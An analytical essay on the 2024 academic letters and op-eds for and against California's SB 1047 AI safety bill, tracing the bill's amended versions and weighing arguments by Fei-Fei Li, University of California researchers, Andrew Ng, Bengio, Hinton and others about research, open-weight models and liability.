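# Academic letters and op-eds on California's SB 1047: the dispute over research and innovation

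## The bill and the academic letters about it

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) was a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive artificial intelligence models and let the state sue developers who neglected them. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. The Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 in May and sent it to the Assembly, the legislature's lower house. The dispute grew over the summer. By 12 August, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024), no other AI bill in the state that year had drawn more disdain from large technology companies, startup founders and investors. Meta and Google had written to lawmakers to oppose it, as had the startup incubator Y Combinator together with more than 130 founders.

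Academics took both sides. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned that the bill would "cripple public sector and academic AI research", as quoted in Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*. Researchers across the University of California signed a statement against it. Its best-known academic supporters were Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who both won the Turing Award for their work on deep learning; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; and Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard. Both sides made claims about what the bill would require, but Wiener amended it during the dispute, so judging a claim requires knowing what the text required at the time.

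### What the final text required

The AI models at issue are very large sets of numbers called parameters or weights. Training adjusts those numbers by exposing the model to data. Engineers measure the computing this takes in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each a single step of arithmetic. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on additional data, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Once the weights are released, the developer has no practical way to recall them, which is why several clauses of the bill depended on whether a developer still controlled a model.

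The final bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) as both houses passed it, applied to "covered models". These were models whose training both used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, at average cloud prices when training began. The developer estimated the cost, and the estimate had to be reasonable. The smallest computing cluster that met the bill's definition had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, it would take nearly twelve days to reach 10^26 operations.

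A developer could also create a new covered model by fine-tuning an existing one with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. That developer then took on the duties for the new model. Copies and lesser modifications counted as "covered model derivatives", and the developer of the original model remained responsible for them.

The enrolled bill's definition of a derivative appears to contain a drafting error. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning stayed within 3×10^25 operations *and* cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 was neither a covered model nor, under the fine-tuning clause, a derivative. The drafters probably copied the cost condition from the definition of a covered model without reversing it. Since the act also called for a liberal construction of its terms, a court might well have interpreted the clause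 to avoid this result.

The duties all pointed at one kind of outcome, "critical harm". The legislature defined this as:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for;
- the same scale of harm from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the conduct would be a serious enough crime if a human did it;
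- other grave harms of comparable severity.

The bill excluded a harm if the model only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or if the developer's work had not caused or materially enabled the harm. It covered discrimination, misinformation and job losses only if they reached the bill's threshold for harm.

Developers had to do most of the work before training a model. They had to secure it against theft and unsafe modification, including by sophisticated attackers. They also had to be able to stop its training or operation promptly, which the bill called a "full shutdown" and critics called a "kill switch". Each developer had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, how it would test the model, how the tests allowed for changes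 other people might make later, and when it would shut the model down. The developer then had to put senior staff in charge of following the protocol, review the protocol every year, publish a redacted copy, and show the full version to the state's Attorney General on request.

A developer had a second set of duties before releasing a model or using it for anything other than training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. It had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for those other purposes. The developer made that judgement itself. No agency issued a licence, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer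 Protection (2024) stressed in its June analysis of an earlier version.

The bill required a senior officer at the developer to sign a statement of compliance within 30 days of a model's release and every year after that. From 1 January 2026, the developer also had to hire an independent auditor each year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. It had to report any safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, to the Attorney General within 72 hours. Companies renting out large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and be able to shut down what those customers were running.

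The bill protected employees who took concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. Employers could not block such disclosures or retaliate for them. The protection extended to contractors and to unpaid advisors working on critical risks. It also applied to warnings about models too small to be "covered models" if the employee had reasonable cause to believe the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

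The Attorney General would enforce the bill through civil suits. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used for training, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The court could also award damages and issue injunctions. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, the court would consider the quality of its protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those for similarly powerful models from other developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks.

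Finally, the bill proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access to computing beyond the large companies. Academics on both sides had an obvious interest in it, but the bill only set up a 14-member consortium to design the cluster and report to the legislature by 1 January 2026. It called for reasonable efforts to place the cluster within the University of California. Even the consortium depended on money from a later state budget.

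### Three versions of the bill

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of SB 1047, from the February draft to the enrolled bill of September. The three that matter most for the academic dispute are the California Legislature's texts of 5 June and 3 July and the enrolled bill. The 3 July text stayed current until 19 August, so everyone who wrote about the bill in the first half of August was writing about that version. The enrolled bill includes the amendments that Wiener announced on 15 August and the legislature printed on 19 and 22 August.

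| | 5 June | 3 July (current on 6 August) | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of care | "Reasonable assurance" that the model has no hazardous capability, or that safeguards suffice | "Reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm | "Reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| Perjury | Certification under penalty of perjury | Certification under penalty of perjury | Signed statement of compliance, with no perjury clause |
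| Frontier Model Division | New body in the Department of Technology | New body in the Government Operations Agency, under a board of five | No division; the agency issues rules, subject to a board of nine |
| Fine-tuning | A model stops being a derivative above 25 percent of the original computing | A new covered model from 3×10^25 operations, whatever the cost | A new covered model from 3×10^25 operations, if the cost also exceeds $10 million |
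| Full shutdown | All copies in the hands of the original developer or a cluster operator, with an exception for standard open licences | Training, "a covered model", or all derivatives the developer controls | Training, plus covered models and derivatives the developer controls |

The June text included a "limited duty exemption", which let a developer exempt a model from most duties by certifying, before training, that the model would not come close to having a hazardous capability. The Assembly committee removed the exemption later in June. It also added yearly outside audits and let the Frontier Model Division revise the computing thresholds from 2027, but not the $100 million floor.

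The standard of care had already changed once. Early drafts required developers to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, and the June amendments replaced that phrase with "reasonable assurance". The July text specified only that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. Reasonable care is the ordinary negligence standard, which courts have long applied by considering what a reasonable person would have done in the same situation. Giving reasonable assurance means vouching for a result, while taking reasonable care means acting carefully, though it is harder to say how much that difference would have mattered in court.

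Until the August amendments, the bill would have allowed an officer who falsely certified compliance to be charged with perjury. The enrolled bill has no such clause. Nathan Calvin wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that existing law on filing false documents with a public agency would apply instead. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors, so his descriptions need checking against the bill's text. They are accurate on the main points.

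They hold up on the Frontier Model Division, for instance. Under the July text, this new regulator would review certifications, issue guidance, charge fees and update the thresholds. The amendments removed it and gave its essential tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency, whose rules would need approval from the Board of Frontier Models. That board grew from five members to nine, with two seats for academics with AI expertise instead of one for any member of academia. The amendments also removed an advisory committee on open-source AI, which had been part of the Division.

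The new $10 million floor for fine-tuning would at first have changed less than it seems. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3×10^25 operations, the computing threshold for fine-tuning, cost $30 million, so anyone who reached that threshold would already have passed the floor. The floor would start to matter if computing became much cheaper or if the agency lowered the computing threshold after 2027. It guaranteed protection in both cases because no agency could alter it. Under the July text, a researcher fine-tuning a large model could rely only on the Division's future restraint.

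Supporters of open models had worried that only a closed model could meet the "full shutdown" requirement, as MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explained. The June text addressed this with an exception for models under licences that the developer did not grant case by case, as is normal for open-weight models. The July text dropped the exception and listed three things a shutdown could cover. The second was "a covered model", and only the third, derivatives, was qualified by the words "controlled by a developer".

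The Assembly committee did not think this required a developer to be able to switch off copies on other people's machines. In its June analysis of a draft with the same three-part wording, it assured open-source users that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch". That is the better reading, because an unmodified copy counted as a derivative and the control condition applied to derivatives. But in early August, a reader had to combine two definitions to see this. The enrolled bill settled the question by applying the control condition to covered models as well.

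Several smaller changes also favoured developers. Developers no longer had to specify their tests before training began, only to choose a testing procedure and record the actual tests before release. A duty to publish uniform prices was removed. Penalties now depended on actual harm or an imminent threat, whereas under the July version any violation from 2026 onward could have led to a penalty.

But some of the revisions made the bill stricter. The first compulsory audit was now due in 2026 instead of 2028. Developers had to publish their protocols, whereas the July text had required them only to send copies to the Division. The July text barred commercial or public use of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The enrolled text barred any use except training, evaluation and legal compliance, including a company's private use of its own model. The bill also no longer required harm or an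 imminent threat for an injunction, although ordinary California law still made injunctions hard to obtain. Calvin's overview does not mention the new audit date or the wider ban on use, either of which may have been added after he wrote it.

### Who wrote what, and when

The academic texts came in two clusters, one in the first half of August and another around the end of the legislative session. Li published her op-ed in *Fortune* on 6 August. The next day, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) expressed their "strong support" for the bill to the governor and the leaders of both houses in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. The University of California statement was public by 9 August, when it was reported by CalChamber (2024), the news service of the state's chamber of commerce, which opposed the bill. Bengio (2024) answered Li by name in *Fortune*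 on 15 August.

Lessig followed with his own article. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for the bill, summarised it in *California's AI Safety Bill Heads to Governor's Desk* as an argument that large technology companies want to avoid regulation, despite what they say. A wider group of academics then came out in support of the bill in the week before 9 September, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). This was evidently the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*.

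| Date (2024) | Author and form | Addressee | Signatories | Version addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 August | Fei-Fei Li, op-ed | Readers of *Fortune* | 1 | 3 July |
| 7 August | Bengio and colleagues, letter | Governor Newsom, Senate leader McGuire, Assembly Speaker Rivas | 4 | 3 July |
| By 9 August | University of California researchers, statement of opposition | The public | Faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students from at least five campuses | 3 July |
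| 15 August | Bengio, op-ed | Readers of *Fortune*, in reply to Li | 1 | 3 July, on the day Wiener announced his amendments |
| August | Lawrence Lessig, article | General readers | 1 | 3 July or amended text, depending on the day |
| 2–8 September | Academics including Lessig, open letter | The public | A group; the bill's sponsors later counted over 70 academic supporters in all | Final text |

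Politicians were also opposing the bill at this time. Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from San Jose, sent Wiener a letter of opposition on 7 August, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House of Representatives, came out against the bill on 16 August, according to a notice on Publicnow. Amendments known by 19 August met some of the critics' objections, but that day House Science Committee Democrats told Speaker Rivas that the bill would still push developers towards closed models.

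These dates affect whether an author described the bill accurately. A complaint about perjury was accurate on 6 August but would have been wrong two weeks later. Likewise, the professors who wrote in support on 7 August could not yet cite a reasonable-care standard or a $10 million floor for fine-tuning. Bengio's op-ed is harder to judge because he probably worked from the July text but may have known what changes were coming.

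The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August 2024 by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate agreed to it the next day by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

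## The case against the bill: Fei-Fei Li and University of California researchers

Most academics who opposed SB 1047 predicted that it would lead companies to release fewer open-weight models, and that university research would suffer because it depends on those models. They gave different accounts of how this would happen, and some thought the bill had deeper faults. Fei-Fei Li's version of the argument spread most widely, and both CalChamber and Reason quoted it within the month.

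### Li's four arguments

Li (2024) published *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill...* in *Fortune* on 6 August, when the July version of the bill was current. She co-directed Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute and had founded ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers used to train and compare image-recognition systems. She believed good AI policy encourages innovation, sets appropriate restrictions and softens the side effects of those restrictions. She thought SB 1047 would do the most damage to the public sector, universities and "little tech", which were already far behind the large technology companies.

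Her argument about liability runs like this:

1. When someone misuses a model, the bill makes both that person and the model's original developer liable.
2. No developer can predict every use of a model, and new coders and entrepreneurs are especially badly placed to try.
3. Developers who face liability for uses they could not predict will protect themselves by building and releasing less. (Li leaves this step unstated.)
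4. So the bill will make developers pull back and act defensively.

The premise about misuse overstates developers' liability under the bill. Under the July text, a developer was liable for breaching its own duties, such as the duty to give reasonable assurance against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but was not automatically liable for someone else's misuse. Li could have replied that the difference would be small in practice, because a misuse that killed many people would suggest that the developer's assurance had been wrong. That worry is fair under the "reasonable assurance" standard but weaker under the "reasonable care" standard that replaced it.

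Nobody can predict every use of a model, but the bill required developers to consider only critical harms. The relevant question is whether developers can foresee those harms, which Li did not discuss. The new coders she had in mind would have had duties under the bill only if their training or fine-tuning passed its thresholds.

Her argument about open-source software starts from the "kill switch":

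1. The bill requires every model above the threshold to include a mechanism for shutting it down at any time.
2. Programmers who worry that someone will delete the programs they download will be slower to write code and collaborate.
3. So the requirement will devastate the open-source community.

The July text is better read as not requiring a developer to shut down copies outside its control, and TIME's report on the supporters' letter described the contrary view as something "some critics believe". But Li's second premise is about what programmers fear, and a mistaken fear could deter them as much as a justified one, at least until someone corrected it. Wiener's August amendments, which limited the shutdown duty to models the developer controlled, should have removed most of the grounds for that fear. Li also moved from shutting a model down to deleting it, but the bill required only shutdown.

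Li credited the open-source community with innovations "ranging from GPS to MRIs to the internet itself". GPS and the early internet began as US Department of Defense programmes, so they are better examples of public investment than of open-source development. They would have supported another of her arguments, that the government should spend much more on public-sector AI.

Universities come into the op-ed through their dependence on other people's models:

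1. Academic research cannot advance without collaboration and access to models and data.
2. Computer science students learn by studying open-weight models.
3. Universities have far less data and computing than the large companies, so they cannot easily build replacements. (Li states the disadvantage and leaves the consequence to the reader.)
4. The kill switch will shrink the supply of open-weight models.
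5. So the bill will be a "death knell" for academic AI.

None of these premises depends on the bill regulating universities, so supporters could not answer the argument merely by noting that university models were too small to be covered. They had to show that companies would keep releasing large open-weight models despite the bill. The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which Li supported only by citing the kill switch. Her conclusion also goes well beyond the premises. Even if companies had stopped releasing models above the threshold, students could still have studied smaller models and those already released. Universities might have fallen further behind the most advanced systems, which would have seriously harmed some kinds of research but fallen far short of ending academic AI.

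Li's last objection was that the threshold was arbitrary. She described the bill as covering models that used a certain amount of computing power "or" cost $100 million to train, but a model had to meet both conditions. Her main complaint was that a threshold based on size had nothing to do with harms such as bias and deepfakes, and that the bill ignored those harms. She claimed that the bill failed to address the issues "it was authored to solve", but Wiener had written it to prevent mass casualties and comparable disasters. Her complaint makes more sense as a view that the legislature should have dealt first with harms people were already suffering. According to CalChamber, Zoe Lofgren took the same view in her letter to Wiener and listed more harms, including misinformation, environmental damage and lost jobs.

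In the same passage Li conceded that academic models "fall beneath this threshold" today. But she added that if the country moved investment from private to public AI, universities would begin to train models large enough for the bill to cover. She had spent the past year urging President Biden to adopt a "moonshot mentality" towards AI education and research, and she worried that the bill would penalise universities if the policy she recommended succeeded. She did not estimate how much funding this would take or when a university might spend $100 million on computing for a single model. Whether the bill would then have covered that model depends on several other clauses.

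The op-ed does not mention CalCompute, the public computing cluster, though it was the only part of the bill that came close to offering what Li wanted. After the August amendments, a coalition of eight organisations complained in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) that the legislature had reduced CalCompute to "a mere feasibility study" and that the cluster might never exist.

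Li quoted no clause of the bill, cited no study, and named no developer who had changed plans because of it, though op-eds often omit such details. Her experience gives her some authority on what university researchers need, but less on how a court would read the bill. That matters because all four of her arguments begin with a claim about what the bill said. She asked for uniform rules that supported open-source development rather than rejecting regulation altogether, and ended by offering to work with Wiener on a different bill.

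### The University of California letter

Researchers at the University of California criticised the bill more broadly in an open letter titled "Academic Researcher Concerns". The passages discussed here come from CalChamber and from Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047*, which quoted different parts of what is almost certainly the same letter. Both organisations opposed the bill, so they had every reason to choose the most forceful lines. CalChamber led a business coalition against the bill, and Context Fund belonged to a coalition of eight organisations that asked Newsom to veto it.

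CalChamber's description of the bill was also out of date. It placed the Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology, as the June text had, but the July text had already moved the division to another agency. CalChamber's direct quotations from the letter are therefore more reliable than its paraphrases.

Context Fund counted 70 signatories: 43 academics from California, 21 academics from elsewhere and six people from industry. According to CalChamber, they included faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students from seven University of California campuses: Berkeley, Davis, Los Angeles, Riverside, San Diego, Santa Barbara and Santa Cruz. Postdoctoral researchers and graduate students from Stanford and the University of Southern California also signed, so the number from the University of California was probably below 43.

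The signatories signed as individuals, and the university took no position through the letter, although the wording could mislead a hurried reader. They introduced themselves as "students and faculty of the University of California", praised the university as a world leader in AI research and predicted that the bill would harm it. The coalition of eight organisations then told Newsom that "academics from world-leading universities" opposed the bill, citing in a footnote the web page of Context Fund, a member of the coalition.

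The letter mainly argued that SB 1047 tried to solve "questionably real problems using scientifically unfounded methods". The signatories called their perspective "researcher-centric" and, like Li, predicted that the bill would discourage open-source releases and so hold back research. They also raised two objections that Li had not.

One objection concerned what the researchers called the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting and 'capability' assessment". The bill depended on both, because developers had to assess each covered model's dangers before release. Testers might ask a model for help making a pathogen and have biologists grade the answers, or give it access to a computer network and see whether it could break in. They would then have to estimate what a determined attacker could do with the same model, perhaps after training it further. If the model did poorly, it might lack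 the ability, or the testers might not have found the right way to elicit it. Forecasting the risk of a disaster also requires assumptions about how many people would attempt an attack and what other obstacles they would face.

Other opponents had similar doubts. Kenneth Stanley, an AI researcher and former computer science professor quoted by Context Fund, thought the bill naive about what anyone could do "before a model is even trained". He said researchers might not feel safe trying out ideas if the law could hold them responsible for the attempt. Lofgren said that the science of AI safety was still in its infancy, and that the bill relied on guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, had not yet written. The coalition called the harms in the bill "entirely theoretical" and said that nobody had yet misused a large general-purpose model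 to cause mass casualties.

Stanley's objection is the most persuasive of these, because nobody can test a model before it exists. The August amendments partly addressed it by letting developers decide on the actual tests later.

If testers cannot reliably tell whether a trained model is dangerous, they cannot reliably tell that it is safe either. Calling the forecasts unscientific does not settle whether lawmakers should wait for better methods or require precautions in the meantime. The signatories also made forecasts of their own, predicting that the bill would be bad for education, innovation and economic development at the university, in the state, across the country and around the world. Neither CalChamber nor Context Fund quoted any evidence for this.

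The other new objection was to "the insufficiency of near-term carve outs for open-weight models". CalChamber did not say which exemptions the signatories had in mind. In the July text, the most likely were the rule that made anyone who heavily fine-tuned a model responsible for the result, and the clause that limited shutdowns to derivatives the developer controlled. The signatories may have called them "near-term" because the Frontier Model Division could change the computing thresholds from 2027, and an exemption might then stop protecting researchers.

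Even with a permanent exemption of this kind, open-weight developers would have remained responsible for copies of their models fine-tuned with fewer than 3×10^25 operations, and far less fine-tuning than that can often remove a model's safeguards. A company that kept its weights private could prevent outsiders from doing this, or at least monitor their attempts. The signatories had reasonable grounds for thinking the duties would burden open developers more than closed ones, though it does not follow that open developers would have stopped releasing models.

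The AI Alliance, an association of organisations that develop and use AI and favour open development, opposed an earlier version of the bill in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. The bill's stated aim was to keep AI innovation "accessible to academic researchers and startups, in addition to large companies", but the AI Alliance argued that requirements nobody could meet would reduce that access.

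### The Caltech letter and the Berkeley-led veto letter

Staff and alumni of the California Institute of Technology also wrote a letter. In the one sentence that Context Fund quoted, they called the bill a "significant threat to our ability to advance research" because of its "burdensome and unrealistic regulations on AI development". Context Fund did not give the number of signatories. It is unclear from the sentence whether they expected the bill to burden Caltech directly or to cut off access to models that companies would otherwise release. The concern about access is easier to defend, because Li had conceded that academic models were below the threshold.

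After the legislature passed the bill, a group led by Berkeley computer scientists urged Governor Newsom to veto it. In *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, Stoica, Gonzalez, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) wrote that the bill would stifle open-source AI development and discourage investment and small businesses. They said they would accept regulation that was "grounded in evidence" and made AI safer while promoting innovation. The letter is only a few sentences long and offers no evidence for its predictions.

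One copy of the letter has 228 signatures and is dated 16 September 2023, evidently a mistake for 2024, since the bill did not exist in 2023. At least four people appear on the list twice. Only about twenty signatories listed a university affiliation, eight of them at the University of California. Most of the others were founders, executives, investors and engineers. The academics included Surya Ganguli of Stanford and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton. LeCun signed as a professor at New York University, but he was also chief AI scientist at Meta, which had written to lawmakers opposing the bill. The list is good evidence that some prominent computer scientists wanted a veto, but weak evidence of how common that view was in universities.

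Some signatories explained their views more fully in messages to the governor than the letter did. Joseph Gonzalez of Berkeley wrote that the bill would "kill open-source development of models" that researchers needed, including for AI safety work. Arun Rao, an adjunct professor at UCLA, used almost the same words and added that the state's academic community would be "severely hobbled" if startups left. Ganguli argued that open source had been vital to operating systems and computer security, and that the law should regulate particular uses of AI without frightening people away from releasing models.

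William Wang, who held a chair in AI at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Newsom that the bill would divert money and effort from core academic programmes and so lower the quality of AI teaching and research on the university's campuses. Unlike Gonzalez's prediction, Wang's depends on the university itself having compliance costs, and he did not say what they would be. A campus would have had such costs only if it trained a covered model or ran a computing cluster large enough to come under the bill.

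In August, Reason quoted Ion Stoica, who directed Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab, as saying that the bill would hurt innovation in California and produce "a more dangerous, less safe world". One possible reason, suggested by Gonzalez's message, is that outside researchers find flaws in openly released models, so fewer releases would mean fewer people looking for flaws. The overall effect on safety would also depend on how much harm people could do with those models, and neither man weighed that harm against the benefit of outside scrutiny.

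### Ng on regulating applications

Andrew Ng, an adjunct professor at Stanford, thought the bill's whole approach was wrong. He also had business interests in AI, including his role as managing general partner of the investment firm AI Fund. Ng's essay for TIME (2024) appeared after the Assembly vote of 28 August, while the bill was on its way to Newsom.

Ng argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, and that whether it helps or harms people depends mostly on what they use it for. He compared it to an electric motor, which can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that a law shouldn't make the motor's maker liable, because the maker cannot guarantee that nobody will put it in a bomb, and that it makes more sense to regulate the blender or the bomb. His examples of the right approach were a bill against non-consensual deepfake pornography, which the US Senate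 had passed unanimously in July, and the Federal Trade Commission's action against fake product reviews.

The comparison fits some harms better than others. A motor contributes very little to what makes a bomb dangerous, and SB 1047 already excluded harms that a developer's work had not caused or materially enabled. But a model might one day supply what an attacker lacks, such as the expertise to grow a pathogen. Regulating the application would then mean relying on existing laws against mass murder, which such an attacker has already decided to break. Authorities can pursue the harms in Ng's two examples case by case, and a law that deters most offenders does a great deal of good there. Deterring most potential attackers may not be enough when an attack could kill thousands.

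Ng also argued that the bill would harm open models, but for a different reason than Li. He thought developers would find its requirements so confusing that they would have to hire "armies of lawyers", a cost that would fall hardest on free, open-source software. He expected fewer open models as a result, which would keep academic researchers from studying the most advanced systems and finding their faults, and would make AI less safe and less competitive. Ben Recht, a Berkeley computer scientist quoted by Context Fund, likewise expected the bill to "empower people with more resources".

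This argument does not depend on the kill-switch requirement, so the amendments weakened it less than they weakened Li's. It is less convincing about who would have to pay for compliance. An open-source project without any income could not have trained a covered model, because the computing alone would have cost more than $100 million, and a company that could afford that could probably afford lawyers too. Ng's conclusion could still hold for such a company if it earned little from giving a model away, since even a modest legal cost might then lead it to keep the weights private. He gave no figures for the cost of compliance or for what companies gain from open releases, so his essay does not show how likely this was.

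He had explained the mechanism in more detail in his newsletter before the August amendments. Ng's *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024) is the only one of these academic texts to work through the bill's wording. The bill required developers to certify that they had analysed "the nature and magnitude of critical harms" that a model might cause, and had adopted protections that were "appropriate in light of the risks". Ng asked how a team of developers could swear to this under penalty of perjury when leading researchers disagreed about both the harms and the protections. He expected that some would pay for expert advice and others would not release their most advanced work.

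Perjury means knowingly swearing to something false, so an honest mistake would not have been perjury. Ng partly acknowledged this when he suggested that developers could use expert advice to show that they had not meant to lie. He reasonably argued that the threat of perjury charges might frighten people anyway, and Wiener's amendments removed that threat.

The changes also resolved Ng's complaint about the Frontier Model Division, whose board he thought lobbyists could easily capture. He had warned that the Division could change the amount of fine-tuning that brought a model under the bill until even small teams had to hire an auditor. The $10 million floor ruled that out. The University of California signatories may have feared the same thing when they called the exemptions "near-term". In his later essay for TIME, Ng agreed that the changes had made the bill "less bad", which few of the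 other academic opponents acknowledged.

Ng also objected in his newsletter that a developer might adopt safeguards that seemed reasonable, and a jury might decide years later, when opinions about AI had changed, that they had not been. This objection applied equally to the final text. The Attorney General would have enforced the safety duties through civil suits, although Ng wrote as if a developer could be criminally convicted. Other industries face the same uncertainty under negligence law, but they can usually point to established practices, and AI developers in 2024 had few.

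Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute and a signatory of the Berkeley-led letter, took this further in his message to Newsom. He argued that the safest way for a developer to avoid liability would be to do exactly what everyone else was doing. Trying a better safety method would bring legal risk, he said, so safety practice would freeze. The final bill partly supports his argument, because it told courts to compare a developer's protocol with those for similarly powerful models. But it also told them to consider how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks, which would have counted against a company that just copied its rivals.

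### What kinds of claim the opponents made

Anyone can check a claim about the bill's text by reading the version that was current when the author wrote. Checking an empirical claim requires evidence about how AI research and development worked at the time. Forecasts are harder to test because Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody could observe its effects. The best available test is to look at similar laws and at how developers behaved in other circumstances. Evidence alone cannot settle a value judgement, though it can show how much is at stake.

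The opponents could have cited the evidence on open models in a July report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency. The report advised the government not to restrict open-weight models for the time being and to watch for new risks. Lofgren referred Wiener to it in her letter, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), but neither Li nor the veto letter mentioned it. Ng did not mention it either, and cited the Federal Trade Commission instead.

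| Kind of claim | Claim | Made by | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill's text | Developers are liable when others misuse their models | Li | None |
| Bill's text | Every model above the threshold needs a "kill switch" | Li | None |
| Bill's text | Developers must certify vague requirements under penalty of perjury | Ng's newsletter | Quotations from the bill before the August amendments; the opinion of an unnamed state lawyer |
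| Empirical | Academic models were below the threshold in 2024 | Li | None |
| Empirical | Risk forecasting and capability assessment are unscientific | University of California signatories, quoted by CalChamber | None in the quoted passages |
| Empirical | Open models help safety research and competition | Ng's essay | The Federal Trade Commission, on competition only |
| Forecast | The bill would discourage open development or open releases | Li; University of California signatories; Stoica and colleagues; Ng | None beyond analogies with earlier software |
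| Forecast | Better-funded universities would cross the threshold | Li | None |
| Forecast | The bill would divert resources from University of California teaching and research | William Wang, in a message with the veto letter | None |
| Forecast | The bill would make the world less safe | Ion Stoica, quoted by Reason | None in the quoted passage |
| Value judgement | Lawmakers should deal with bias and deepfakes | Li | None |
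| Value judgement | Lawmakers should regulate applications and leave the technology alone | Ng | The electric-motor analogy; measures against deepfake pornography and fake reviews |
| Value judgement | AI regulation should be grounded in evidence and promote innovation | Stoica and colleagues | None |

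## The case for the bill: Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, Russell and other academics

Academic supporters of SB 1047 gave two different answers to the charge that it would hold back innovation. In early August, four professors called the charge false. A month later, they and 77 other academics accepted that companies might withhold some models because of the bill, but argued that this would not always be a loss. The later answer addresses the critics' concerns more directly, because Li and the University of California researchers had worried mainly that companies would release fewer open-weight models.

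### Five reasons why innovation would not suffer

Bengio and colleagues shared their letter of 7 August exclusively with TIME. They called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. To show how light it was, they said it did not create a licensing system, require government permission before training or release, or impose strict liability, which would make a developer pay for a catastrophe however careful it had been. This was accurate, although the "reasonable assurance" standard in the July text was stricter than ordinary care.

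Unlike some other advocates of regulation, Gabriel Weil (2024) did not count the bill's lack of strict liability in its favour. In *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, he welcomed an earlier version as an important first step but argued that the creators of the most advanced models should be strictly liable for the harm those models cause.

The four professors wrote that catastrophic risks were "probable and significant enough" to justify safety testing, and that some might emerge within years. They cited their own expertise but no study or test result. Some investors had dismissed the risks as science fiction, and the professors replied that companies should then have no objection to being accountable for them. That is a good reply to objections about liability after a disaster, but the bill also required developers to write safety protocols and eventually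 pay for audits, whether or not anything went wrong.

They then took up the claim that the bill would hamper innovation and drive startups out of California. They called it "false for multiple reasons":

1. The bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which only the largest startups could afford.
2. Large developers had already made voluntary commitments to take many of the same safety measures.
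3. Similar regulations in Europe and China were more restrictive.
4. The bill applied to every developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were, and large companies would not abandon the world's fifth-largest economy to avoid basic safety rules.
5. The public was losing confidence in AI, and the bill's safety checks would strengthen the confidence that AI companies needed to succeed.

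"False" is too strong for a forecast about a bill that had not yet passed. The five reasons could make the forecast unlikely, though some contribute much more than others.

The point about the $100 million threshold is nearly right for the July text. It leaves out people who did enough fine-tuning to create a new covered model and companies that rented out large computing clusters, but few startups belonged to either group. More importantly, the threshold does not resolve Li's worry about people who would have had no duties under the bill but used models made by companies that did.

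The large developers had already promised to do much of what the bill required, which suggests that compliance would have cost them little. But later in the letter, the professors argued that nobody could rely on those promises when companies had "such massive incentives to do otherwise". The law would have added little cost or safety if companies were going to keep their promises, and more of both if they were not. The two arguments fit together best if some companies would have kept their promises and others would not. The cost would then have fallen mostly on the less careful companies, and the careful ones would no longer have been at a competitive disadvantage. Even careful companies would have faced a new risk, though, because the Attorney General could have sued them under the law, whereas breaking a voluntary promise does not lead to such a lawsuit.

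The professors' comparison with Europe and China supports the bill only if the stricter rules there had done little damage. They did not say which provisions they had in mind or what effects those provisions had. Daniel Jeffries, the president of Kentauros AI, wrote in a message to Newsom published with the *Open Letter* for a veto that European regulations were killing the continent's startups and that California was in danger of making the same mistake.

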